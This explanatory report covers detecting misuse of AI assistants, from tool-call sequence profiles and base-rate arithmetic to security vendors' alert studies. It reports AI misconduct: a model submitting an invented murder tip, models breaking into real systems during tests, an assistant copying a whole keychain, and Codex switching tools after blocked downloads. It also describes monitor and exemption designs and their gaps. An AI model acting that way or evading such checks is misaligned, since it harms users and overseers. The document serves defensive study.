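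These results are less informative about false alarms because the researchers kept adding mismatches to the database until their test messages produced none. The zero score for normal mail therefore partly reflects how they built the database. For a follow-up paper, *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) also collected normal activity from people using the programs in a live environment, which is a fairer source.

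The same method works on an assistant's tool calls. With *k* = 1, the detector looks only at adjacent pairs. If a session has *n* calls, it has *n* − 1 pairs, and if *u* of those pairs never occurred in training, then:

share of unseen pairs = *u* / (*n* − 1)

Suppose the training log contains these three legitimate sessions:

| Training session | Adjacent pairs |
|---|---|
| `read_calendar`, `read_contacts`, `send_message` | calendar → contacts; contacts → message |
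| `read_calendar`, `read_contacts`, `send_message`, `write_calendar` | calendar → contacts; contacts → message; message → write calendar |
| `read_location`, `search_web`, `send_message` | location → web search; web search → message |

Two of the seven pairs are repeats, so the profile contains five distinct pairs. In a new session, a prompt injection leads the assistant to look up an address, open a private file and send it off:

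`read_contacts`, `read_files`, `send_message`

The session's two pairs are contacts → files and files → message. Neither is in the profile, so the session scores 2/2, or 100%, and the detector will flag it at any threshold below that. The detector needs no description of the attack, but a high score doesn't show that the session was an attack, since a legitimate request that nobody had made before could score just as high.

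The score depends on the length of the session. A session with two pairs can score only 0%, 50% or 100%. If the same two unseen pairs occurred in a session of 101 calls, the score would be 2%, and a threshold of 50% would miss them. Forrest and colleagues reported both the number and the share of mismatches, and noted that the attacks they studied were mostly very short. For an assistant that works for hours, a detector would work better if it scored short stretches of the session separately.

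The profile also contains only function names. It doesn't record which file the assistant opened or who received the message, just as the 1996 method ignored the values passed to system calls. This kind of detector doesn't catch misuse that resembles the profile.

### Predicting the next event

A database of pairs gives the same weight to a pair that occurred once and a pair that occurred ten thousand times. It also keeps no record of what came before the previous call. Later systems replaced the database with a model that predicts the next call.

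DeepLog, which Min Du and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the best-known early example. It first reduces each log line to a numbered event type. A neural network trained on normal logs then takes the latest events and assigns a probability to every type that could come next. DeepLog flags the next event if its type is not among the most probable few. Whoever runs DeepLog chooses how many types to accept, and accepting more means fewer alerts.

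In the example above, both training sessions that started with the calendar and the contacts continued with a message. A network trained on many such sessions would give `send_message` a high probability at that point and `read_files` a low one. It could also learn that a file search is normal after one opening and unusual after another, which pairs can't express. But because the network represents event types only as numbers, it has no information about an event that never occurred in training. It couldn't distinguish a new function for reading the weather from one for exporting every password.

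### What language models add

A language model can use the meaning of the text in a log. It can recognise `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` as a private key even if no previous session contained one, and it can give a reason for its answer in plain language. It doesn't necessarily need a profile of the user. But it also reads any text an attacker has put in the log, which could include instructions meant for the model.

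In *From Noise to Signal* (August 2026), Henshaw and Karmakar compared three language models with a rule-based detector and a statistical one. They set up a small network with a monitored Linux computer and an attacking computer, generated hundreds of login events, and condensed them into 75 scenarios. They rated each scenario's severity from 0 to 5 and treated ratings of 2 or more as anomalous, which gave 24 normal scenarios and 51 anomalous ones. Twenty of the anomalous scenarios were borderline, with a rating of exactly 2.

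The rule-based detector was Wazuh with its standard login rules. The statistical detector was part of OpenSearch, a program for searching and analysing logs. It flags sudden changes in numbers such as failed logins per interval. The language models were fairly small and dated from 2024 and 2025.

| Detector | Anomalous scenarios detected, of 51 | Borderline scenarios detected, of 20 | False alarms, of 24 |
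|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45 | 16 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| Wazuh rules | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 13 | 3 | 0 |

Llama detected 88% of the anomalous scenarios, compared with 31% for Wazuh's rules and 25% for OpenSearch. GPT-OSS did badly because only 22 of its 75 answers were in the required format, though it classified 21 of those 22 correctly. In two repeat tests with the same settings, it gave 29 usable answers each time. The online service that ran the model may have caused this problem, rather than the model itself.

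The comparison heavily favours the language models. Wazuh and OpenSearch worked from log events, while the models received a written summary of each scenario, such as "Multiple failed SSH login attempts followed by successful login from same IP." Whoever wrote that summary had already picked out the relevant events and connected them, which is much of the work of detection. An analyst could also write a correlation rule for this pattern. The models' instructions also listed seven warning signs, including logins from places too far apart to travel between and retries at perfectly regular intervals. Henshaw and Karmakar acknowledge that they didn't test the models without these cues or on raw logs, and that the result doesn't prove that the models' understanding of the text caused the improvement.

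The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because 51 of the 75 scenarios were anomalous. Llama's accuracy was 89%, Wazuh's 52% and OpenSearch's 49%, but a program that called every scenario anomalous would have scored 68%. The false-alarm rates come from only 24 normal scenarios. Llama raised two false alarms, a rate of 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 26%. At the top of that range, an analyst would have to deal with a false alarm for about one in four normal scenarios.

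The study is good evidence that even a small language model can classify a clear written account of suspicious logins. It covered only logins, so it's weak evidence about assistants. It's also weak evidence about whether a model could find the same patterns in thousands of raw entries. Newer models are much more capable and could score higher.

### Setting the threshold

A detector that produces a score raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold usually raises the detection rate, the share of misuse cases that cause an alert. It also tends to raise the false-alarm rate, the share of legitimate sessions or events that cause one. Moving the threshold to improve one rate risks worsening the other, unless the scores for misuse and legitimate activity don't overlap.

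As a small example, Forrest and colleagues published the scores from their 1996 experiments without choosing a threshold, so readers can try several. Their results for a window of 11 include seven recordings of successful attacks and a forwarding loop, a setup error in which two mail accounts keep sending the same message back to each other. The loop slows the computer down, but nobody intended harm.

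| Alert if the score exceeds | Attack recordings flagged, of 7 | Forwarding loop flagged? |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0.2% | 7 | Yes |
| 2.0% | 5 | Yes |
| 2.5% | 4 | No |

The loop scored 2.3%, higher than three of the attack recordings, so any threshold high enough not to flag it also misses those three. In this case an administrator might be glad of the extra alert. But with an assistant that handles hundreds of varied requests, many more unusual but harmless events would score in the middle of the range.

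People often choose a threshold of 3 for deviation scores out of habit. If the daily counts follow a bell curve, only about one normal day in 740 will score above 3. But counts of an assistant's actions are often zero and occasionally large, so the bell curve is a risky assumption. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, guarantees only that at most 1/*d*² of values lie more than *d* standard deviations from the mean, which is one in nine for *d* = 3.

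A safer approach is to measure the false-alarm rate directly. The operator sets aside some legitimate sessions, builds the profile from the rest, and then scores the ones set aside. If the threshold is just above 99% of those scores, roughly one in every hundred new legitimate sessions will cause a false alarm, as long as new sessions resemble the old ones. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how many sessions there are and how rare misuse is. If the training log contains undetected misuse, the detector will learn to treat it as normal.

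Tests of detectors also have a less obvious threshold, which is the severity at which a scenario is labeled anomalous. Henshaw and Karmakar treated a severity of 2 as anomalous. If they had drawn the line at 3, the 20 borderline scenarios would have counted as normal. With the same alerts, Wazuh's detection rate would then have been 39% (12 of 31) instead of 31%, and its false-alarm rate 11% (5 of 44) instead of 4%.

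### Using both methods together

Security teams can usually use both methods together. Forrest and colleagues noted in 1996 that many systems combined signatures with profiles, such as IDES, which grew out of Denning's work.

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to raise an alert when either one does. This catches everything that either method would catch, but it also produces the false alarms of both. It improves detection only to the extent that the two methods miss different things. In the August 2026 study, Wazuh's rules detected 16 of the 51 anomalous scenarios and OpenSearch detected 13, so together they would have detected at most 29, and only if no scenario was detected by both. Requiring both methods to agree would have removed the single false alarm, but it would have detected at most 13 scenarios.

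The methods can also run in sequence, with a fast detector checking the whole log and a slower one examining only what the first flagged. Henshaw and Karmakar describe an earlier system, LogRAG, in which a language model rechecks entries that another component has marked as anomalous. This can remove false alarms, but it can't recover misuse that the first detector missed. If Llama had reviewed only OpenSearch's alerts, it would never have received the 38 anomalous scenarios that OpenSearch missed. Having the model read every scenario avoids that problem but takes longer. In the study, Qwen took an average of 0.8 seconds per scenario and Llama 1.9, which may be fine for one person's assistant but adds up quickly across a large company.

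The two methods can also improve each other. When an analyst finds that an anomaly is real misuse, they can write a signature for it, so the next case produces an alert with a name and an explanation. Forrest and colleagues suggested something similar, comparing stored signatures to the memory cells of an immune system. When an anomaly turns out to be harmless, the analyst can add it to the profile or write an exception, as Elastic did for OpenClaw's two network commands. Each exception makes the alerts more useful, but an attacker who knows about it can try to make an attack fit it.

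## How few false alarms, and how short a delay, does a useful detector need?

When misuse is rare, a detector that flags one legitimate session in a hundred will produce alerts that are nearly all false. For half its alerts to be real, it may need to flag only about one legitimate session in 100,000. The acceptable delay depends on the action. An overnight check may be soon enough for an unwanted calendar entry, but an alert can stop a message or a payment only if it comes before the assistant acts.

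### From the false-alarm rate to precision

The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test by its error rates and forgetting how rare the thing it looks for is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed how much this matters for security alerts. Axelsson starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, when one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

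The same calculation works for an assistant's sessions. If *b* is the base rate (the share of sessions that are misuse), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, Bayes' rule gives:

precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The fraction is the share of all sessions that are misuse and raise an alert, divided by the share that raise an alert for any reason.

Suppose a company's assistant handles 1,000,000 sessions a day and 10 of them are misuse. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 9 of the 10, but it also flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 legitimate sessions. Its precision is 9/10,009, or about 0.09%. If each alert takes an analyst ten minutes, the company needs more than 200 analysts to find those nine cases.

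A better detection rate hardly helps. A detector that caught all 10 cases would still have a precision of only 0.1%. The false-alarm rate matters much more:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Real alerts per day | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.0009% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 9 | 90% |

Half the alerts are real when (1 − *b*)*f* equals *bd*, which here requires a false-alarm rate of 9/999,990, or about 9 in a million. The required rate rises roughly in proportion to the base rate, so if misuse were ten times as common, about 90 in a million would be enough. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a detector is useful, since a program that never raised an alert would classify 99.999% of these sessions correctly.

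Axelsson's example was a small network with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. At a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, about two-thirds of the alerts are real if the detector catches every intrusion, and 58% are real if it catches 70%. At one in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of the alerts are real. Axelsson assumed the number of intrusions because real figures were hard to get.

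Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a longer version from 2000, also considers how many false alarms people will tolerate. No experiments had tested this on security staff, so Axelsson turned to studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. These studies suggested that most people would already distrust an alarm that was false half the time. That may be too pessimistic for an alert that someone can check in seconds, but it makes a target of 50% true alarms look modest.

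A published false-alarm rate also means little without its unit. Axelsson's rates are per event, with each event covering ten log records. King and colleagues recorded sessions that averaged about 3,500 system events. If a detector scored every event separately and wrongly flagged one in a million, it would raise a false alarm in about 0.35% of sessions that long, or 3,500 sessions a day in the example above.

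It is also hard to prove that a detector's false-alarm rate is this low. If a detector raises no false alarms in *n* legitimate sessions, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 9 in a million, a tester would need about 333,000 varied legitimate sessions without a false alarm. King and colleagues had 4,047 sessions in total. Even if all of them had been harmless and a detector had flagged none, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.07%, or about 740 false alarms a day. Small tests can therefore only rule out detectors that raise too many false alarms for a large service.

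### One person's device

Suppose one person's assistant handles 50 sessions a day, with the same base rate and the original detector. Misuse occurs about once every 2,000 days, or five and a half years, and the detector raises a false alarm about every two days. The precision is still 0.09%, because it doesn't depend on the number of sessions.

The workload is much smaller, though, and the user judging the alerts often has better information than an analyst, because they usually know whether they asked the assistant to, say, email their landlord. If each alert takes ten seconds to answer, the user spends about three hours on false alarms for every real case the detector catches. That could be worth it if the misuse would take days to fix.

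But this assumes that the user reads the thousandth alert as carefully as the first. After years of false alarms, many people will approve whatever is on the screen. Axelsson mentions old advice for burglars to get past an alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to it going off. At a false-alarm rate of 9 in a million, the user would see about one false alarm and one real alert in six years, so fatigue would hardly be an issue, but they might well have forgotten what the alert meant.

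The base rate on a single device also isn't constant. If the user installs a malicious extension that misuses permissions in 5 of the next day's 50 sessions, the base rate for that day is 10%. The same detector, with its 1% false-alarm rate, then has a precision of 91%. Precision calculated from an average base rate is therefore too low for a compromised device and too high for all the others.

### When the alert arrives

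Waiting tends to improve a detector's evidence, but it reduces what anyone can do about the misuse. A detector that scores a tool call before the call runs, as Microsoft Defender does through its hooks, can block it. However, it can use only what has happened so far, and the assistant has to wait for the result. A detector that runs a few minutes later can use the whole session. A slower program that runs overnight can compare the session with weeks of activity and with other people's devices.

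Suppose a hidden instruction makes the assistant send the user's calendar to a stranger instead of texting Ana. The earlier steps may look normal, and the clearest evidence, the message's recipient and content, appears only in the last call. A detector can prevent the harm if it checks that call before it runs, but if it checks a minute later, it can only tell the user what was sent.

Some actions are easier to undo than others. A user can delete a calendar entry, and a backup may restore a lost file. A bank can only sometimes reverse a payment, and the recipient may already have read a sent message. It makes sense to reserve fast, resource-intensive checks for sending, paying and deleting, and to score most reading later. An assistant could also hold each outgoing email for a minute while a detector examines the session. Few people would mind that delay for a refund request, but it would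 be irritating for a message saying they will be late.

Assistants can do a lot of damage between checks. In the case where 48,000 files were lost in 103 seconds, a detector that ran every five minutes would have had about a two in three chance of not running until all the files were gone.

False alarms lengthen the delay because analysts must check them to find the real cases. Ten analysts who spend ten minutes on each alert can check 480 in an eight-hour day. If they choose at random from the 10,009 alerts in the company example, each real alert has about a 5% chance of being checked. The detector flags 90% of misuse, but the analysts find only about 4% of it that day, and the backlog grows by about 9,500 alerts. While alerts wait, other records that an investigator needs, such as OpenClaw's runtime logs, may disappear.

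### What to do with an alert

An alert can lead to anything from a note in a file to the loss of a permission, and people will tolerate fewer false alarms when the response is more disruptive. The table below converts guesses about how many false alarms one user would tolerate into false-alarm rates, assuming 50 sessions a day. The precision figures use the base rate and detection rate from the earlier example. All of these numbers are illustrative, and no experiment supports the second column.

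| Response | False alarms a user might accept | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Record the alert | Five a day | 10% | 0.009% |
| Ask the user | One a week | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Pause the session | Two a year | 0.01% | 8% |
| Revoke a permission | One in five years | 0.001% | 45% |

The lower rows are probably too favourable, because a threshold strict enough to reach those false-alarm rates would usually lower the detection rate too.

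Recording an alarm takes none of the user's time, but it prevents harm only if a person or another program follows it up. Asking the user can stop a harmful action if the question shows the real recipient and content. The assistant's own summary is less reliable, since injected text may have influenced it. If a thief has the owner's unlocked phone, the thief can answer any question shown on it, so it would be better to send the question to another of the owner's devices.

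Pausing a session can leave a task half finished, for example with a flight booked but no hotel. A false alarm rate of 0.01% would interrupt each user about twice a year, but a company with a million sessions a day would have to deal with about 100 wrongly paused sessions daily.

Revoking a permission affects every later task, and the user may not understand why the assistant has stopped working properly. But of these responses, only revocation protects future sessions from a malicious extension that nobody has identified yet. Even then, the assistant may reach the same data by another route.

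A detector can vary its response with the score, recording low scores, asking about higher ones and pausing only for the highest. It can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to alerts, because acting on every alert is wasteful when intruders are rare and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

A simple version for an assistant would pause it only after four alerts in one day. With 50 legitimate sessions a day and a false-alarm rate of 1%, four or more false alarms would occur on about one day in 630. In the earlier example of the malicious extension, the detector would flag at least four of the five misuse sessions 92% of the time. Both figures assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful. Someone planning a wedding may make dozens of unusual requests in a day, and all of them could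 cause false alarms. The rule would also miss a web page that hijacks a single session, and it would let the extension act several times before anyone intervened.

### A false tip that took ten weeks to find

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several cases from the company's own tests and internal work. In one category, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have.

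In the best-known case, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it used the tip form to report having seen "someone matching the description" nearby. The sighting was invented, and the page contained no description. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the police dated the tip to 18 July and said Anthropic had told them that it discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days later. The police said Anthropic notified them on 7 October, and they called the delay "unacceptable".

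The delay probably did little harm in this case. The police website had marked the tip as spam, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it was never forwarded to investigators. If investigators had received the tip, they could have spent weeks looking for a person who didn't exist before Anthropic knew anything was wrong.

A list of forbidden actions wouldn't have caught the tip either. The instructions told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out forms, according to Anthropic, as quoted by ABC News. A rule that flagged every submitted form would have caught the tip, but probably also many harmless submissions, because the test consisted of trying things on web pages.

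Anthropic has since built tools that blocked all the cases it described, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). This check is useful, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, and the result doesn't show how often the tools would block legitimate work. Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

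Anthropic had already searched about 481 million transcripts that summer for a more serious problem. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude broke into real systems during security tests, which prompted the search. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

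Reading the 9.2 million transcripts at ten minutes each would have taken people about 190,000 working days, so a search on this scale needs a program for the second stage too. The scan found the four known incidents again, which is encouraging but doesn't show how many unknown ones it missed. The report came out 19 days before Anthropic is said to have discovered the false tip. The two findings don't conflict, because the company considers the tip much less severe than a break-in.

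One of the four break-ins happened in January 2026, but Anthropic identified it only in August. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it because the company hadn't realised that some other sessions also had internet access. Staff found those sessions' transcripts while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A faster or more accurate detector would not have shortened the delay, because it would not have had the right logs.

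## What have existing security tools reported about assistants at work?

Security companies report that coding assistants often trigger rules written to catch intruders, and that almost all of these alerts come from legitimate work. The main evidence is three studies from 2026. Sophos looked at which rules assistants triggered in one week, Intezer classified about 73,000 alerts related to AI, and Elastic reconstructed several days of activity on one developer's Mac. All three companies sell security products, and each judged for itself what was harmless.

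### One week of rule matches

Sophos makes an endpoint security tool, software that records what programs do on a computer and raises alerts or blocks actions. Its *When AI agents look like attackers* covers seven days of Windows data from June 2026. Sophos selected the matches to its detection rules that came from coding assistants and the programs they started, and sorted them by the attacker's aim each rule describes. It counted machines rather than events, so an assistant that repeated an action 50 times on one laptop counted once.

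Among the Sophos rules that block an action, 56.2% of hits were for credential access, which means attempts to reach stored passwords, login cookies and keys. Another 28.8% were for execution, which means running code in ways that attackers favour. Sophos also has silent rules, which record an action without blocking it. Their hits were mostly for evasion (38.5%) and "command and control" (34.0%), the kind of traffic an intruder uses to direct a compromised computer. Sophos attributes these hits to assistants making network calls and starting other programs.

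These percentages describe the mix of hits, not how often assistants cause them. Sophos doesn't publish how many machines it covered, how many assistants triggered nothing, or how many hits intruders caused on the same rules, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate or precision from the data. The sample may also be small. The three largest blocking categories had shares of 56.2%, 28.8% and 4.1%, which match counts of 41, 21 and 3 out of 73 to one decimal place. Larger counts could produce the same percentages, but if the real counts are close to these, a few more laptops would noticeably change the mix.

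The credential rule that triggered most often matches any program that uses Windows' data-protection function to decrypt secrets stored by the browser. In Sophos's example, Claude Code did this through a browsing skill from GStack, a popular package of extensions for coding assistants. Sophos considers the activity "almost certainly benign", because the assistant was automating a browser session, but thinks blocking it was correct. The two judgements are compatible because the rule describes an action that did happen.

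Other cases were harder to explain. Claude Code closed a running browser, then started a script that read the browser's stored credentials. It also listed the logins in Windows' built-in credential store. Sophos writes that the listing alone would be enough to get an analyst on a call. In another case, Cursor wrote a script into the Windows startup folder, so it would run at every login. The file's name suggested a link to an application called EZConvert, but Sophos could not confirm the script's purpose without its contents.

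Some rules matched only because an assistant's command was styled like an attacker's. Sophos wrote one such rule more than five years ago to catch a text-formatting trick that attackers used to disguise commands. Assistants now write commands with similar formatting, and Sophos has narrowed the rule.

### When a blocked assistant tries another tool

In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official site, python.org. It first used certutil, a Windows certificate tool that can also download files. Sophos blocked that attempt and another one a second later. About ten minutes later, Codex tried several more variations. Three seconds after those failed, it switched to bitsadmin, a Windows file-transfer tool, and a different rule blocked that too.

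Defenders used to read this kind of switching as a sign of a human intruder. Most malicious software follows steps that its author fixed in advance, so blocking a step often stops it, but a person who gets an error message can try something else within moments. Microsoft's *Human-operated ransomware attacks* (2020) contrasted ransomware that spreads by itself with "hands-on-keyboard" attacks, in which people explore a network and adapt to what they find.

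Sophos's Adaptive Attack Protection relies on the same distinction. It switches a computer to a stricter mode when it detects a hands-on-keyboard attack (Sophos, 2023). This mode blocks actions that are usually harmless but that attackers often abuse, which gives administrators time to remove the intruder. In the June data, this feature accounted for the 4.1% category. In every case Sophos examined, an assistant had tried to run a little-known program, and none of the programs appeared malicious.

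However, switching tools has never proved that a human was at work. Huntress' *Codex Red*, an account of a break-in on a Linux computer, describes a malicious script that tried five prewritten ways of downloading a file, one after another, until one worked. Codex presumably chose its next step after seeing the previous one fail, as a person would, but the security tool's record of a failed download followed by a different one could look much the same for a script, Codex or a person.

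### What 73,000 alerts contained

Intezer's study is much larger. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from the security teams of many companies. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43%, concerned AI. Intezer sorted these by the activity behind each alert:

| Class | What Intezer included | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Noise | Legitimate activity that triggered a rule written before assistants existed | 94.1% | 68,700 |
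| Risk | A genuine exposure without a break-in | 5.8% | 4,200 |
| Real attack | A confirmed compromise or an attacker's operation | 0.02% | 15 |

The real attacks that Fishbein confirms were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, such as a fake invitation to an OpenAI summit. None of the real attacks was a compromise caused by an organisation's own assistant. The "AI-related" category includes both fraudulent emails about Gemini and commands that Codex ran, so the 0.02% isn't the precision of a detector for misused assistants. That precision would be zero on Intezer's classification.

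Fishbein's post attributes no confirmed attack to an organisation's own assistant, but that result depends partly on what counts as an attack. In one case, an assistant that needed a single login token copied every secret in a Mac's keychain, the built-in password store, to a temporary file. Fishbein classes this as a risk because no attacker was involved. But a user who wants one token has hardly authorised a file containing all their passwords, so this was probably misuse as well. In another case, Cursor used a memory-copying technique that intruders use to steal passwords, probably while troubleshooting. The post lists this case under real attacks, despite confirming none by an organisation's own assistant.

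Some harmless activity set off alerts with very alarming labels. The installer for Claude's desktop app, which had a valid signature from Anthropic, triggered ransomware alerts at several companies. Another rule reported a possible remote-control connection when Codex was only checking which ports were free on the developer's own machine. One rule at one customer produced 55% of all alerts with a "critical" verdict because a coding assistant was setting up its working environment. An analyst working through the queue in order of severity would have spent a lot of time on that customer. For the noisiest rules, between 77% and 99% of alerts were benign.

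Intezer sells software that handles alerts automatically, so it benefits from finding that most alerts need no human attention. Its system closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts without an analyst seeing them, sent 5.4% to a person and flagged the rest for follow-up. It judged only 79.8% to be benign, so it must have closed at least 1.9%, or about 1,400 alerts, that it hadn't judged benign. Fishbein doesn't report how many of the 4,200 risks were among the alerts the system closed.

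### How fast the alerts are growing

Fishbein reports that AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that they grew 18-fold in six months. Both figures imply roughly the same monthly growth. A rise of 685% means that June had 7.85 times as many alerts as February, which is an average growth of about 67% a month over four months. Growing 18-fold in six months requires about 62% a month.

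The 685% figure is the better one to quote because it covers February to June, which Fishbein chose for the stable reporting across regions in those months. Fishbein gives no dates for the six-month figure, but a period that long must include time outside the stable window. The post also describes the number of alerts as "doubling and tripling month over month", which can't be true of the whole period, because doubling every month would have produced a 16-fold rise from February to June.

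Neither figure shows that assistants became more dangerous or that each one caused more alerts, because more employees may have started using them and Intezer was adding customers during the study. The post also describes the 685% as a rise in AI's share of all alerts in one place and as a rise in the number of AI alerts in another. The two rises would be equal only if the total number of alerts had stayed constant.

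In CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026), which covers July 2025 to June 2026, assistants triggered detection leads at 2.5 times the rate of people. A lead is only a first hint that something may deserve attention. CrowdStrike generates more than 14 million leads a day but sends customers about 36,000 notifications a year. It doesn't report how many of the assistants' leads turned out to be malicious.

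### Running without permission prompts

The main risk in Intezer's data was assistants running with their permission prompts turned off. Developers turn the prompts off because they interrupt long tasks, and the work was legitimate in every sample Intezer examined. These sessions were also the largest source of false positives, but a security team that dismissed the alerts would miss the sessions where an injected instruction could do the most damage.

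Turning approval prompts off removes a chance for a person to stop a harmful command, even if user approval is not a reliable barrier. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package* describes malware that started coding assistants on developers' computers with the safeguards off and had them search for sensitive files. The malware chose the setting, so a developer who always kept the prompts on would not have been safe.

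Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that Claude Code's permission-bypass mode skips both prompts and safety checks, except for a few especially dangerous actions. Anthropic recommends it only in isolated environments where Claude Code can't cause damage, and lets administrators disable it. A rule described in Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* raises a medium-severity alert each time an assistant starts with permissions bypassed. The rule detects a risky condition, not misuse itself, so a developer who works this way every day will trigger it every day. Elastic suggests exceptions for particular computers or groups of users, which makes sense for a test machine with no internet access.

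Since version 2.1.283, Claude Code normally starts interactive sessions in a mode where a second model reviews many actions in place of the user. By default, that model blocks commands that would expose a local program to the internet or print a working password, though Anthropic warns that the mode doesn't guarantee safety. An investigator needs to know which mode a session was in, because the second model may have checked the assistant's actions even if the user saw no approval prompts.

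### Four days on a developer's Mac

Elastic took the opposite approach to Intezer and followed one computer closely. Two separate searches of its data had led to the same Mac on 23 July 2026, and Elastic then worked back through the previous days:

| Date | What the security tool recorded |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Malicious-file alerts for programs that create private network connections |
| 21 July | A script contacted an outside analytics service, and a general-purpose program touched Claude Code's memory file |
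| 22 July | A sharp rise in alerts about programs that assistants had started |
| 23 July | Logins through temporary public addresses, a new tunnel, and background jobs to keep the tunnels running |

A tunnel gives a program on a laptop a public internet address, so people elsewhere can reach it without changing the firewall. On 23 July, a script running under Claude Code checked a login page at such an address until the page responded, then sent a username and password and retrieved spending figures. The session also opened a second tunnel and installed background jobs that would survive a restart. One checked every minute that the public link still worked.

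Elastic could not decide between two explanations. The developer may have asked Claude Code to publish a dashboard that ran on the laptop, and the assistant may then have tested it. This is plausible because the tunnel services are free and popular with developers, and the logins were followed by requests for ordinary business figures. Alternatively, someone may have been using the assistant to keep unauthorised access to the laptop. Repeated checks of a remote address resemble malware reporting to its controller, and the script sent a password through an anonymous tunnel. Some status messages were in Cyrillic script, but this is weak evidence of anything beyond the writer's language.

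Some of the evidence was missing or inconclusive. The security tool hadn't captured the options used to start the tunnel, so Elastic reconstructed what a typical command would look like. The script discarded the page's responses during its login checks. Reputation services had flagged the tunnel providers' addresses, but attackers and developers both use those providers, so the flags don't distinguish an attack from development work. Elastic also cites the session's setting for permission prompts. According to Anthropic, the option Elastic names makes the no-prompt mode available but doesn't turn it on, so it doesn't establish that the assistant was acting without approval.

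The largest gap in Elastic's account is the lack of both the developer's request and any explanation from the developer. A request such as "put my dashboard online and keep it running" would have made the harmless explanation much more likely, though not certain.

The Linux break-in shows how much a transcript can help analysts tell an assistant's commands from an intruder's. In March 2026, a developer was using Codex to build two web applications and also asked it about a noisy fan. According to Huntress, a hidden cryptocurrency miner was causing the noise. Codex slowed the processor, which quietened the fan but left the miner running. Other intruders were active on the computer, and when the developer installed Huntress's security tool, it raised alerts about both Codex's commands and the intruders'. Analysts took a long time to separate the two, but succeeded by reading Codex's session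 and chat logs and matching timestamps.

### Exempt the assistant, or keep the alert?

The companies broadly agree that some old rules need changing, but they differ in emphasis. Fishbein first recommends tuning the noisiest rules so that a developer running a coding assistant doesn't trigger a top-severity alert. Elastic prioritizes keeping alerts about passwords, tunnels and persistence (changes that let a program survive a restart), and it warns against closing them automatically just because Claude or Cursor started the activity. Sophos wants to adjust some rules and leave others alone.

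The Hacker News, a security news site, uses Sophos's findings to make a more specific proposal, which would exempt assistants from rules about odd formatting or repeated downloads but keep every rule about credentials. The exemption could depend on the program that started the activity, the folder it worked in, or the reputation of the site it downloaded from. Relying on the site's reputation seems safest, because it would have let Codex fetch Python from python.org while still causing an alert for a download from an unknown address.

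An exemption based only on the assistant's identity is much riskier. A prompt injection or a malicious extension acts through the same program as a legitimate request, so the exemption would cover it too. It could also cover an outside intruder. Huntress believes the attackers on the Linux computer probably got in through a flaw in one of the developer's web applications. If Codex had started that application, the intruders' commands would have counted as started by Codex, and the exemption would have hidden the break-in.

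Keeping every alert also takes up analysts' time. Spending ten minutes on each of Intezer's 73,000 alerts would have taken about 1,500 working days and found roughly 15 attacks, many of which a phishing filter might have caught. Blocking an action can also lead an assistant to try other methods, as it did with Codex, and the rules may not cover the next one.

The choice matters most for credentials. Exempting assistants from execution rules alone would remove 28.8% of the blocking hits in Sophos's data but leave the 56.2% that concern credentials. Some of those alerts are avoidable. Elastic notes that Claude Code's documented behaviour includes reading its own login token from the Mac's keychain, so an alert on every keychain access would go off during normal use. A narrow exception for that token would remove the false alarm, and the rule would still catch an assistant that copied the whole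 keychain. For credentials, tunnels and persistence, such exceptions look better than a general exemption because a single missed case can do serious harm. However, none of the three studies tested either policy.

Another option is to keep individual alerts at a low priority and raise the priority when several occur together. A rule from Elastic (2026), last updated on 25 November, groups alerts by the assistant that started the activity and reports a critical case only when at least two different detections occur under the same assistant. It ignores nine named detections, up from four in an earlier published version. The ignored detections include those for persistence and credential access by assistants, presumably because these already have their own alerts.

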